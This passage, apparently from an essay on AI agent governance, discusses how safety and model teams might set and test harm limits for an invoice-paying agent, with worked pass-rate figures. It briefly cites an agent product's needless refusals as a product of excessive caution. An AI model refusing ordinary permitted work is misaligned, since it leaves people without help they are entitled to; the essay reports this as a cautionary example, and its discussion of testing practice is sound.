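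Under the shared arrangement, each team does what it does best. For the invoice agent, the safety team might allow one unwanted payment in 100,000 clicks and test the agent on screens that the model team hasn't seen. Suppose it finds a rate of one in 20,000, five times the limit. The model team could cut misclicks by 80%, or the product's developers could get the same effect by raising interception from 90% to 98%. The developers could instead release the agent with permission to read invoices but not to pay them. The safety team can accept any of these changes, provided that the agent then passes its tests.

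Such a limit should cover unwanted payments whatever their cause. If it covered only misclicks, an agent that never misclicks but regularly pays the wrong supplier would meet it.

This arrangement also has a drawback, because a strict test will often block an agent that is safe enough. If the limit is one harmful click in 100,000 and the test requires none in 300,000, an agent with half the allowed rate has only about a 22% chance of passing, and an agent with a tenth of it has about a 74% chance. The company can run a longer test and tolerate a few failures, but it has to agree on that beforehand, or every failed test will lead to a negotiation.

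A safety team may also be too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but rarely for a useful agent that was never released. Operator's needless refusals show what such caution can produce. Senior managers who are accountable for both safety and usefulness could set the limits for each class of damage and leave the safety team to apply them. The team must also be able to enforce those limits. If a manager can waive them whenever a competitor releases a product, the company has in effect left the decision to the model team.

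This arrangement can address the complaint that limits go out of date. Ren and colleagues think the list of safety problems changes as models improve. If several successive agents pass by a wide margin, the safety team can test less often and spend the time on other work, then return to full testing when an agent gains a new permission or starts working in new software.

None of this covers errors that arise after the model leaves its developer. The agent that clicked at twice its intended coordinates probably needed a fix in the software around it, which may well have belonged to another company. A model developer can test its own products and publish the results, but a company that builds an invoice agent on someone else's model has to test the finished agent on its own screens, with the permissions it intends to grant.
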